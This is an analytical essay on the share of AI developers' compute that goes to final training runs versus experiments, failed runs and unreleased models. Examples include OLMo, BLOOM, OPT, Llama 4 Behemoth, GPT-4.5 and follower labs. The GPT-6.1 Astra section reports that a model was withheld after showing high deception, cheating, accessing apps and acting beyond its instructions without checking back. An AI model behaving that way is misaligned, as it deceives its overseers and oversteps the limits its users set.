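The multiple for the institute's previous models was much lower. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity used to develop and train models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. During each run, they recorded the power draw of the GPUs in one server more than once a second. They multiplied this by the number of servers and added an allowance for cooling and other overheads.

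The developers made 813 development runs, which took 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. About 70% of the electricity went on experiments with the 7-billion and 13-billion models. Final runs used 913 MWh, which gives a multiple of

(459 + 913) / 913 ≈ 1.5.

The 913 MWh include 84 MWh for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Under the definitions used here, that energy counts as development. Moving it there leaves 829 MWh for final runs and raises the multiple to about 1.7.

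The later paper on Olmo 3 misstates this result. It puts development at about half of all compute, roughly equal to the final runs. In the 2025 paper, development used half as much electricity as the final runs, or 33% of the total. Development's share therefore rose from 33% for the earlier models to 82% for Olmo 3, a larger increase than the later paper suggests.

Most of the increase came from a much more extensive search for a good base model, and in particular for good data. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the additional stages of training, but those explain only part of it. Post-training accounted for about a fifth of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. The multiple for pretraining and mid-training alone would still be 4.9, about three times the figure for the earlier models, whose development also included some mid-training experiments.

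### When electricity or carbon can stand in for compute

The older projects reported their development work mainly as electricity use or carbon emissions, because the researchers wanted to measure environmental impact. Electricity is a good substitute for GPU-hours when experiments and final runs use the same kind of chip at about the same power. Cooling and other equipment don't change the ratio between the two if they add the same percentage to both.

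Electricity use and GPU-hours are sometimes the same measurement in different units. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, calculates electricity by multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's power and an allowance for overheads, so dividing by those two numbers gives back the GPU-hours.

Measuring electricity can give a different split from counting GPU-hours, because chips draw less power when they are waiting. During Olmo 3's pretraining, each H100 drew 620 to 649 watts. In reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for the model's attempts at tasks. A waiting chip costs as much to rent as a busy one, so electricity use understates the cost of this work. For Olmo 3 as a whole, development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPUs' energy, so the difference was small.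 It would be larger for a project that spent more of its computing on reinforcement learning.

Carbon emissions also depend on where the electricity comes from. *LLaMA* attributes 27 tonnes to BLOOM, trained on a grid that emits 0.057 kg per kilowatt-hour, and 82 tonnes to OPT, trained on a grid that emits 0.231 kg. Dividing emissions by these rates gives about 470 MWh for BLOOM and 355 MWh for OPT, so OPT used about a quarter less electricity but caused three times the emissions. One of the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo models used 149 MWh, but Morrison and colleagues count its emissions as zero because the supercomputer ran entirely on hydroelectricity.

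We can therefore learn very little about how much computing two projects used by comparing their emissions. It is much safer to use emissions to compare experiments with the final run within one project, provided that both used the same chips on the same grid.

### BLOOM and OPT

BLOOM meets that condition. Hugging Face launched the BigScience workshop to train an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, and dozens of contributors worked on the model for a year. Their emissions estimate covers all the workshop's computing on the Jean Zay supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) attributes about 37% of the emissions to the final run and the other 63% to intermediate training runs, evaluations and other processes. The multiple is therefore 1 / 0.37, or about 2.7.

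Meta's OPT was another attempt to match GPT-3, and its developers released a logbook of what went wrong. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team trained the largest model on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team replaced more than 100 servers. At times the model's error began to rise instead of fall, so the team went back to an earlier saved version and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. They also tried a different training algorithm during the run, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

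Training 175 billion parameters on the planned 300 billion tokens takes roughly 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. At the highest speed the team achieved, 1.47 × 10^14 FLOP per second on each chip, the run would have taken about 25 days. According to the logbook, it took 793.5 hours, or 33 days. Ordinary variation in speed explains some of the difference, but the interruptions, with their repeated work and slow periods, probably account for much of it. An estimate based on the model's size and the highest chip speed would leave out the extra eight days.

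The project multiple for OPT comes from a footnote. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing the largest model emitted 75 tonnes, and add that the total with ablations, baselines and downtime is "roughly 2× higher". This could mean twice as much or, read literally, three times as much. Three times fits better, because *BLOOM* describes its own result, a multiple of 2.7, as slightly less than OPT's.

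The word "baselines" makes the figure even harder to interpret, because elsewhere in the paper Zhang and colleagues use it for the eight smaller OPT models. Those models have 120 billion parameters between them, so if each trained on 300 billion tokens, together they took about 69% as much computation as the largest model. Meta released them too, so their training counts as final runs, not development. Including them would raise F by 69%, so a total of 2 would give a multiple of 2 / 1.69 ≈ 1.2, and a total of 3 would give about 1.8. The search for OPT may therefore have been smaller than the headline figure suggests.

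### LISA: every job behind one research model

The best-known early count is for a far smaller model, LISA, which analyses the grammar and meaning of sentences. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) examines the logs of all the training behind LISA, which Strubell had helped to develop. Development spanned 172 days and included 123 small searches for good settings, totalling 4,789 jobs. The shortest job crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days.

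| Work | Jobs | GPU-hours | Estimated cloud cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model once | 1 | 120 | $52–175 |
| Tuning it for a new dataset | 24 | 2,880 | $1,238–4,205 |
| The whole project | 4,789 | 239,942 | $103,000–350,000 |

The whole project used 2,000 times as much GPU time as one training run. The multiple is so high mainly because the final run took only 120 GPU-hours, which is cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times. Nobody could afford to repeat the final run of a large language model that often, so this multiple shouldn't be used to estimate the cost of developing one.

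Someone with the finished code and settings could train LISA again for at most $175. Adapting it to new data (the middle row) would take about 24 times as much computing, but that is still only about 1% of what the original project used, because most of the search is already done.

### The multiplier in Epoch AI's 2024 estimates

Before company accounts were available, researchers had to use evidence of this kind to estimate the full computing cost of models such as GPT-4. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford University, multiplied the cost of each final run by an assumed factor to account for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. The study gave this factor a median of 2.2 and a 90% range of 1.2 to 4, and applied it to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

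The estimates of total computation as a multiple of the final training run's rest on four pieces of evidence. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took about 14% as much computation as the largest one, so the factor for GPT-3 was at least 1.14, and almost certainly higher because of failures and other experiments. For OPT, the developers estimated that the total was roughly double the final run. For BLOOM, the evidence is given as about 63% of the computation going to smaller models, but this figure probably comes from the carbon estimate, where the 63% also includes evaluations and other processes. Across Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole, experiments were estimated to use half as much computing as training. That would give a factor of 1.5, but "training" there includes retraining and some search for good settings, so the true factor is higher.

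A median of about 2 summarizes this evidence reasonably well. The upper limit of 4 is based more on judgement. Cottier and colleagues had no example of a project with a multiple that high, and argue only that a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the final run.

Most later figures are above Cottier and colleagues' range. The estimates for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI cover whole companies, whereas Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing one model, so the difference doesn't show that they were wrong. Olmo 3 is a fairer test of their range because it is a single project. The range implies that a multiple of 5.6 or more had a probability of about 1 in 200.

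The estimated cost of developing a model depends heavily on the multiplier applied to its final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million in hardware and energy, and that the hardware for its whole development cost $90 million. Multiplying the $40 million by Olmo 3's ratio would instead give about $220 million. The $90 million figure may still be closer, because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, around the same time as BLOOM and OPT. Olmo 3 is a better guide than the 2022 projects for a recent reasoning model with long mid-training experiments and reinforcement learning, but one project is not enough to establish a new standard multiplier.

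## Large training runs that were abandoned or never released

The open projects lost little to large failures. SmolLM3's restart cost about an eleventh as much as a final run, and interruptions lengthened OPT's final run by perhaps eight days. No such figures are public for the big companies, whose losses could be far greater. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final runs. That money could have paid for thousands of small experiments, or much of it could have gone to a few enormous runs that failed. A newcomer would probably have to repeat many of the experiments, but with luck, or by learning from others' mistakes, it might avoid the failures.

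A training run that yields no product may have broken down for technical reasons and been restarted. It may also have finished but produced a disappointing model, or a capable one that the developer withheld as unsafe. Some models were never meant for sale, because the developer wanted them for its own staff or for training other models. OpenAI, for example, used both released models and specialised internal ones to make synthetic data for its 2026 flagship, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

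The compute for all of these runs belongs in R. Whether it also belongs in F depends on what the developer released, not on how well the run went. If a developer reuses the weights of a discarded run in a later release, the training that produced those weights also counts in F. Reused data are harder to classify, as synthetic data generally are.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

The best-known report of failed runs at a leading developer concerns Orion, OpenAI's project to build a successor to GPT-4. Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months. Each run met new problems, and the results fell short of what researchers had hoped for. The first run went more slowly than planned, which, according to ITdaily, raised doubts about how long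 the next steps would take.

The version of the article reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2025) says that a six-month training run can cost over $500 million in computing. That is a typical price for a run of that length, and nothing links it to the actual cost of either Orion run. Many readers nonetheless believed that each run had cost half a billion dollars. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* says so, but in a bracketed sentence that Slashdot added between extracts from the article.

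$500 million is a reasonable typical price for a six-month run. Spread over 183 days, it comes to $2.7 million a day, enough to rent about 57,000 H100s at $2 an hour. That is close to 63,000, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5's cluster. The first Orion run may well have used fewer chips or lasted less than six months, in which case it cost less.

One of the "at least two" Orion runs the Journal reported almost certainly produced GPT-4.5. Orion was OpenAI's internal name for that model, as Fortune (2025) reported when it came out in February 2025. Epoch AI dates the end of its training to around September 2024, before the Journal's article appeared in December. The cost of that run, about $400 million on Epoch's central estimate, is already in F, so adding $1 billion of failed Orion runs to an account of OpenAI's spending would count it twice.

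This leaves at least one earlier run. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, the project had been going for more than 18 months by December 2024, so it began around mid-2023 or earlier. If the earlier run took place in 2023, it adds nothing to R for 2024. If it fell wholly in 2024 and cost the full $500 million, it made up 11% of the $4.5 billion.

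GPT-4.5 also shows how much the accounting depends on whether a developer releases a model. GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers. If OpenAI had not released it, the same computing would have counted as an abandoned run. F would then have included only the roughly $90 million for other models, so OpenAI's final-run share for 2024 would have been under 2% instead of 9.6%, and its development multiple would have been more than 55 instead of about 10.

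### What OpenAI's staff said about preparing GPT-4.5

In a recorded conversation that OpenAI published in 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team described several large derisking runs before the final one. According to ZenML's summary of the conversation, the team used these runs to validate its approach, and the limits of the hardware and software influenced the model's design.

Such runs are large and the developer discards their weights, but they succeed if they reveal a problem in time, so they can't be classed simply as failures or as small experiments. The earlier Orion run may have been partly of this kind. It didn't produce a successful model, but OpenAI learned something from its slow progress about how long a bigger run would take. Someone inside the company could reasonably have recorded it as either a failure or an experiment.

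The cost of the derisking is unknown. If, for example, five test runs had each used a tenth of the final run's compute, together they would have cost $200 million, half as much as the final run. Altman's reported remark about the checks before a large run suggests that this cost had become substantial by 2026.

Some of the preparation was for the training software. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the team could not have trained it "on the precisely same stack as we did with GPT 4". The team changed how the system managed its state, the record of a run's progress, which has to stay consistent across all the machines. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking training runs, the improved system would allow OpenAI to retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. Charging all of the derisking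 to GPT-4.5 would therefore overstate that model's cost.

The test runs missed a bug that the team struggled with during the final run. It was in the sum function of PyTorch, the software library the team used for training. The function went wrong only rarely and did not crash the run when it did, so the team needed a great deal of debugging to trace the errors to their source.

An outsider could easily misclassify the cost of such trouble. Chip time that a bug wastes during the run that produced the released weights is part of that run, so it raises F. Training that the team rolls back, as in SmolLM3's restart, belongs only in R. But Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is based on chips and dates, so it would include rolled-back training in F. The $400 million may therefore already include some failed training, which would make the $4.5 billion remainder slightly too small.

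### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's unreleased Behemoth model used several times as much computing as the Llama 4 models the company released. In April 2025, Meta released two models in that family, Scout and Maverick, and previewed Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth was to have nearly 2 trillion parameters, with 288 billion active on any one token, compared with 17 billion active in each of the other two.

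The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed the release of Behemoth until autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but that it had performed poorly in internal tests. By then the teams working on Behemoth had stopped running new tests, and the leaders of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory had discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model. Meta has not released Behemoth.

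Meta's announcement gave enough detail to estimate the computing, though no total. It put the training data at more than 30 trillion tokens, apparently for the family as a whole. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion, the usual approximation gives

6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta also reported that each GPU achieved 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in Behemoth's pretraining, which used about 32,000 GPUs. At that speed the run needed 37 million GPU-hours, or 48 days, and cost about $74 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The number of tokens is the least certain part of this estimate. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion, and the same range for Behemoth gives a cost of $54 million to $98 million. Restarts and post-training would add to the cost.

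Scout and Maverick together took 7.4 million GPU-hours to pretrain, according to their model card, or about $15 million. So Behemoth used about five times as much computing as both. Counting nothing but the three pretraining runs, the project multiple for Llama 4 was already

(37 + 7.4) / 7.4 ≈ 6,

higher than the multiple for the whole of Olmo 3 with all its experiments.

Meta still got value from this $74 million, because it used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick. A student model learns which token came next and what probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives, which contain more information than the token alone. Meta trained the two models in parallel so that the probabilities Behemoth computed in its own training could serve as targets for Maverick. It ran Behemoth again on data that only Maverick needed.

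An estimator could treat the teacher in three ways. The definition used here leaves Behemoth's training out of F because it did not directly produce Maverick's weights. The European Commission likewise excludes a teacher's training from a student's compute. An estimate of what it took to produce Maverick the way Meta did would include the whole run, and the multiple would fall from 6 to 1. A compromise would include only the computing that produced the targets. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, of which about two make the prediction and four work out how to adjust the weights. So no more than about a third of Behemoth's pretraining, some 12 million GPU-hours, would move into F, and the multiple would be about 2.3.

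Behemoth was a commercial disappointment, but it was still useful as a teacher model for training Maverick. It is hard to judge how useful, since Meta could presumably have used a much smaller teacher if teaching had been Behemoth's only purpose.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

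How much compute OpenAI lost on GPT-6.1 Astra depends on whether the model was trained from scratch or built on an existing one. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the European market on September 3 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Three versions in under three months look like successive rounds of post-training on one base model. The training summary for GPT-6 Astra supports this reading. It describes that model as new, "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and applies its account of the training data to all later releases in the model's lifecycle.

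A shared base is the more likely explanation, but this evidence doesn't prove it. The summary dates from September 2 and does not name GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2, and OpenAI had the resources to pretrain another base model at the same time. The accounts therefore have to allow for the alternatives.

| How OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra | Computing that counts in F | Computing that counts only in R |
|---|---|---|
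| From scratch, with nothing reused | None | The whole run |
| From GPT-6 Astra's base, with GPT-6.2 made separately from the same base | The base, once, through GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1's additional training |
| From GPT-6 Astra's base, with GPT-6.2 continuing from GPT-6.1's weights | The base and the additional training that GPT-6.2 inherited | Any training that OpenAI rolled back |

The cost of GPT-6.1 Astra is not public, but the dates allow a rough upper limit if OpenAI made it by training the finished GPT-6 Astra further. OpenAI was still collecting data for GPT-6 Astra on August 6, which leaves 53 days before September 28 for the further training. If 100,000 of the chips that trained GPT-6 Astra had worked only on GPT-6.1 for all 53 days, they would have supplied 127 million GPU-hours, worth about $250 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips cost more than $2 an hour, but OpenAI is unlikely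 to have given the model the whole cluster for so long.

Even $250 million is under 1% of OpenAI's forecast training budget for 2026, and a run from scratch on the scale assumed earlier for Astra would be 1.5%. Withholding the model could therefore greatly change F for the year but barely change R.

### Failed runs or small experiments?

Failed flagship runs were probably a small part of OpenAI's $4.5 billion remainder in 2024, perhaps a tenth and possibly nothing. To make up half of it, OpenAI would have had to discard four or five runs at $500 million each within the year. The Journal's sources described at least two large runs over about 18 months, and one of them became GPT-4.5. There may have been more, and because the article was about Orion, it may have missed a discarded video or reasoning model. But several further failures on that scale would have been hard to hide from reporters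 who were looking for them.

The rest includes derisking runs, internal models, synthetic data and idle chips as well as small experiments. The OpenAI result also may not apply to other companies, since one unreleased model at Meta took five times as much compute to train as the released models in the same family.

Public evidence does not yet show how any large company's remainder divides between failed runs and experiments. Reporters hear about expensive disappointments, but outsiders don't hear about an ordinary test that used 500 chips for a week. Kyutai could separate the two for Moshi because it had a log of every job. Even the detailed accounts for Olmo 3 combine experiments with failed runs. A developer could show how its own spending divides by listing every run above some size, with its GPU-hours and what became of the weights.

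## Why the shares differ and how far they can be compared

In the cases so far, the final run's share ranges from 0.05% to about 67%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each figure counts rather than in how the developers work.

| Case | Period | Final runs (F) | All R&D compute (R) | Share | Multiple | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $480 million | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | Both estimated, R from reported documents |
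| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $27–36 million | about $290 million | 9–12% | 8–11 | F estimated, R pieced together from disclosures |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $41 million | $180 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | F estimated, R disclosed |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | unknown | above $5.96 billion | unknown | unknown | R derived from a disclosed total |
| Llama 4 | to 2025 | 7.4 million GPU-hours | at least 44 million | at most 17% | at least 6 | F disclosed, R estimated for pretraining only |
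| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | $5.6 million | unknown | at most 90% | at least 1.1 | F disclosed, a few experiments estimated |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 1.49 million GPU-hours | 8.34 million | 18% | 5.6 | Both measured |
| Earlier OLMo models | to 2025 | 829–913 MWh | 1,372 MWh | 60–67% | 1.5–1.7 | Both measured |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 220,000–320,000 GPU-hours | 380,000–480,000 | 58–67% | 1.5–1.7 | F estimated, experiments disclosed |
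| BLOOM | 2022 | 37% of R | all emissions | 37% | 2.7 | Both estimated by the developers |
| OPT | 2022 | a third to a half of R | all emissions | 33–50% | 2–3 | Developers' rough estimate |
| Moshi | whole project | under 4% of R | all GPU time | under 4% | over 25 | Both measured |
| LISA | 2018 | 120 GPU-hours | 239,942 | 0.05% | 2,000 | Both measured |

The cases with the best data on both quantities are research projects, not companies that sell models.

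### Company-years and single projects

The first four rows are company-wide figures, and the others cover one model or family. If released models' own projects take a fraction p of a company's R&D compute, and those projects have an average multiple of m, then

company-wide multiple = m / p.

For OpenAI in 2024, the left side (the company-wide multiple) is about 10.4. If its projects had a multiple of 2.2, the median that Cottier and colleagues assumed for models of GPT-4's generation, they used about $1.1 billion, or 21% of R&D compute. With Olmo 3's multiple of 5.6, they used $2.7 billion, or 54%. These figures show that a company-wide multiple of 10 is compatible with ordinary multiples for individual projects, but they are not estimates of what OpenAI did, because both project multiples come from other developers.

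Project logs, by contrast, understate research compute because they omit work done before the project began. The count for SmolLM3 presumably leaves out two earlier generations of the model, and DeepSeek's table for R1 excludes the training of V3, the model R1 was built on. No log includes the research a team learned from in other organisations' papers. The later a model comes in a line of similar models, the more of the research behind it has already been done, and the lower its own multiple will look.

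### Dollars and operations

Final runs take a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently. How much larger is a matter of assumption, since Denain and Wu give no utilisation figure for experiments. If final runs achieve utilisation u and other work achieves v, a spending share s corresponds to

share of FLOP = s / (s + (1 − s) × v/u).

Suppose that final runs achieve 30% and everything else 15%. The other work then performs half as many operations per dollar.

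| | Share of spending | Share of FLOP | Multiple in dollars | Multiple in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 17.5% | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 21.9% | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 36.9% | 4.4 | 2.7 |

At 10% for the other work, OpenAI's share of FLOP would be 24%.

The gap between u and v may be narrowing as reinforcement learning, which has low utilisation, takes up more of the final run. If a developer's final run is mostly reinforcement learning, its shares of FLOP and of dollars might be nearly the same. A share of GPU-hours works like a share of dollars, so Olmo 3's 18% would also be higher in FLOP if its experiments used their chips less efficiently than its final run did.

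### Timing

Spending has grown so fast that the choice of months matters. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. If spending triples each year, moving a twelve-month window one quarter later multiplies R by

3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32,

an increase of 32%. At Anthropic's fourfold growth the figure is 41%. Applied to OpenAI's $5 billion with F held constant, a window one quarter later lowers the share from 9.6% to 7.3%, and a window one quarter earlier raises it to 12.6%.

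F can move much more abruptly, because it consists of a few large runs. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so OpenAI's share for 2024 would have been under 2% if Epoch AI had counted only models released that year. The result for a single year can therefore depend on whether one model is counted in it. Averaging over several years would help, though at these growth rates the last year would dominate the average.

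Growth also raises the company-wide multiple even if the dates match perfectly. A company does its experiments before the run they are for, so in any given year it is paying for last year's research ideas to become models and for research on next year's larger ones. Suppose each dollar of final run needs k dollars of search, spent on average L years earlier, and the cost of final runs grows by a factor of g each year. Then

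company-wide multiple = 1 + k × g^L.

Suppose every model needs $2 of search per dollar of final run (k = 2). If spending is constant, total spending is 3 times final-run spending. If spending triples every year and the search comes half a year before the final run, the multiple is 4.5. Someone who read 4.5 off the accounts would infer $3.50 of search per dollar of final run, overestimating the search behind each model by three-quarters.

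### Do followers need less research?

A developer at the frontier can learn only by experiment which of many plausible directions work at scale. One that is some distance behind can skip much of this work by reading the leaders' papers, hearing rumours, hiring their researchers, studying how their models behave or training on their outputs. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. Denain and Wu infer that final runs should make up a larger share of followers' compute, since followers can use less of it on experiments.

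MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. There is also evidence that it learned from a leader. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2. Epoch AI estimates that this could have yielded 100 billion tokens of training data, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model.

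Training on that much data would cost MiniMax almost nothing. For a model with 10 billion active parameters, 100 billion tokens take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about $13,000 of chip time at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. MiniMax saved the work of producing equally good data, which would have counted in R but not in F, so the campaign is a plausible cause of a high final-run share. But Denain and Wu don't say when the exchanges took place, and any after 2025 came too late to affect the models in their sample.

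Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern, because it was as much a follower as MiniMax but its share of 12.3% is close to OpenAI's, or slightly below it if the final runs cost only $27 million. Z.ai may also have used distillation. Denain and Wu mention a test by Andon Labs in which GLM-5, a later Z.ai model, often identified itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because a model could learn to do so from AI-written text on the web.

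Three companies are too few to test the hypothesis. It predicts that OpenAI has the lowest share, and in the published figures it does, but that would happen by chance one time in three. The uncertainty ranges also overlap, so even this order is in doubt.

The companies also differ in ways unrelated to following. MiniMax's training spending grew by 38% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, while OpenAI's R&D compute roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. With k = 2 and a lead of half a year, the formula above would give MiniMax a multiple of 3.3 and OpenAI 3.8 from that difference in growth alone. The resulting difference is in the right direction but far too small to explain the gap between 4.4 and 10.4.

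A more basic difficulty, which more data would not remove, is that learning from a leader can make the final run cheaper as well as the search. If it halves the cost of both, the share doesn't change. Most of Epoch AI's evidence about distillation concerns cheaper training. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, using methods that included distillation, and OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them. Such savings lower F, and so lower a follower's share. A follower might also spend what it saves on new experiments. The hypothesis makes a clear prediction only if following reduces the cost of search by a larger proportion than the cost of training.

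Comparisons within one laboratory, such as between Kyutai's conventional text model and its novel speech model, are better evidence for the mechanism. Still, the text model's multiple of about 6.5 is not low for a model that used known methods.

#### Whether spillovers close the gap in computing

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI concludes that followers are unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage by learning from leaders.

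Followers do copy leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10^25. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress during that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models, and researchers move both ways between them.

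Epoch thinks distillation helps more, perhaps by a factor of several, but it works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek distilled R1, which scored 79.8% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. Leaders can keep their best models private so that followers can't distill them, and a follower probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

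Epoch also argues that spillovers cannot have eliminated the cost of research, because the two companies still spent heavily on experiments. That is true, but we can't tell from what they spent how much they saved. Nobody knows what MiniMax would have had to spend without leaders to learn from.

### Is the final-run share falling?

Identifying a trend requires at least two measurements of the same developer. Only the Allen Institute for AI has provided them, and its final-run share fell sharply between the earlier OLMo models and Olmo 3. OpenAI's share may also have fallen in 2025, but the cost of its final runs that year is unknown.

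A dispute about why Anthropic's models have been improving faster also gives a theoretical reason to expect a fall. METR investigated the question for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

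The doubling is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as about 1.9, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The 80% figure is harder to assess because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

#### Tadepalli's model

Tadepalli replied on November 28 that METR had given AI too much of the credit. Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out the computing that researchers use for experiments. His argument uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

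software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about one of Anthropic's models, AI would multiply labour by four if Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI assistance in exchange for each technical employee doing four hours of work in every hour.

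In this model, the gain from one more unit of compute is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55. If AI doubles labour and nothing else changes, that gain rises by 46%, because more good ideas are waiting to be tested. If the price of compute stays constant, the company should then buy more until its compute has doubled too. Progress also doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct help and 36% to extra experiments.

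Whether that contradicts METR depends partly on what counts as a cause. If the extra compute was worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive, AI still caused all 80%, some of it indirectly. The distinction matters more for policy. Tadepalli argues that it strengthens the case for limiting R&D compute, because a company that couldn't buy more compute would get less out of its AI researchers.

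#### If extra compute costs more

The calculation assumes that a company can double its compute without paying more for each additional chip. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli considers this probably false. A company has to buy extra chips in a tight market or divert them from other uses, such as serving customers. Labour's share of the increase reaches 80% only if the price of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with each doubling.

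The algebra supports that figure. If the price rises in proportion to compute^e, a company that gets K times as much labour should increase compute by a factor of

K^(0.55 / (0.55 + e)).

If the price rises 2.5-fold with each doubling, e ≈ 1.32. Compute then grows by a factor of only K^0.29, and labour accounts for 81% of the gain.

Such a steep rise may be plausible. If Anthropic paid the 50% premium assumed earlier for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, the price of additional compute rose by 50% while the amount grew by 48%. That would make e about 1 and labour's part 78%. With a 25% premium, labour's part would be 70%. Both results are well above 55%, but they describe a single quarter of scarcity, and Anthropic was buying compute for its customers as well as its researchers.

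The exponents are no more certain than the price. A company that spends sensibly should divide its budget between labour and compute roughly in proportion to what each contributes, and MiniMax spent 74% of its R&D budget on computing in 2024. If Anthropic divides its budget similarly, labour's exponent is well below 0.55 and Tadepalli's conclusion is stronger.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) shows that the increase in labour needed to double overall progress depends heavily on whether compute grows too. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally and compute doesn't increase, AI must multiply labour by the square of that, or by four to nine, and by perhaps ten once the easier improvements have been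 made. In Tadepalli's version, compute grows along with labour, so multiplying labour by two to three would be enough at the start. Anthropic's staff informally report a labour multiplier of about twelve. If that is accurate, experiment compute can't have grown nearly as much as labour, but self-reports of productivity are weak evidence.

#### What this implies for final runs

Tadepalli's model suggests how the final-run share could fall, though neither the model nor METR's public findings measure that share. A company that spends $10 on final runs and $90 on other R&D compute has a final-run share of 10%. If AI makes it worthwhile to double only the other spending, the share falls to 5.3%. If spending on final runs doubles too, the share stays at 10%. AI could also raise the share by choosing better experiments or stopping bad ones sooner.

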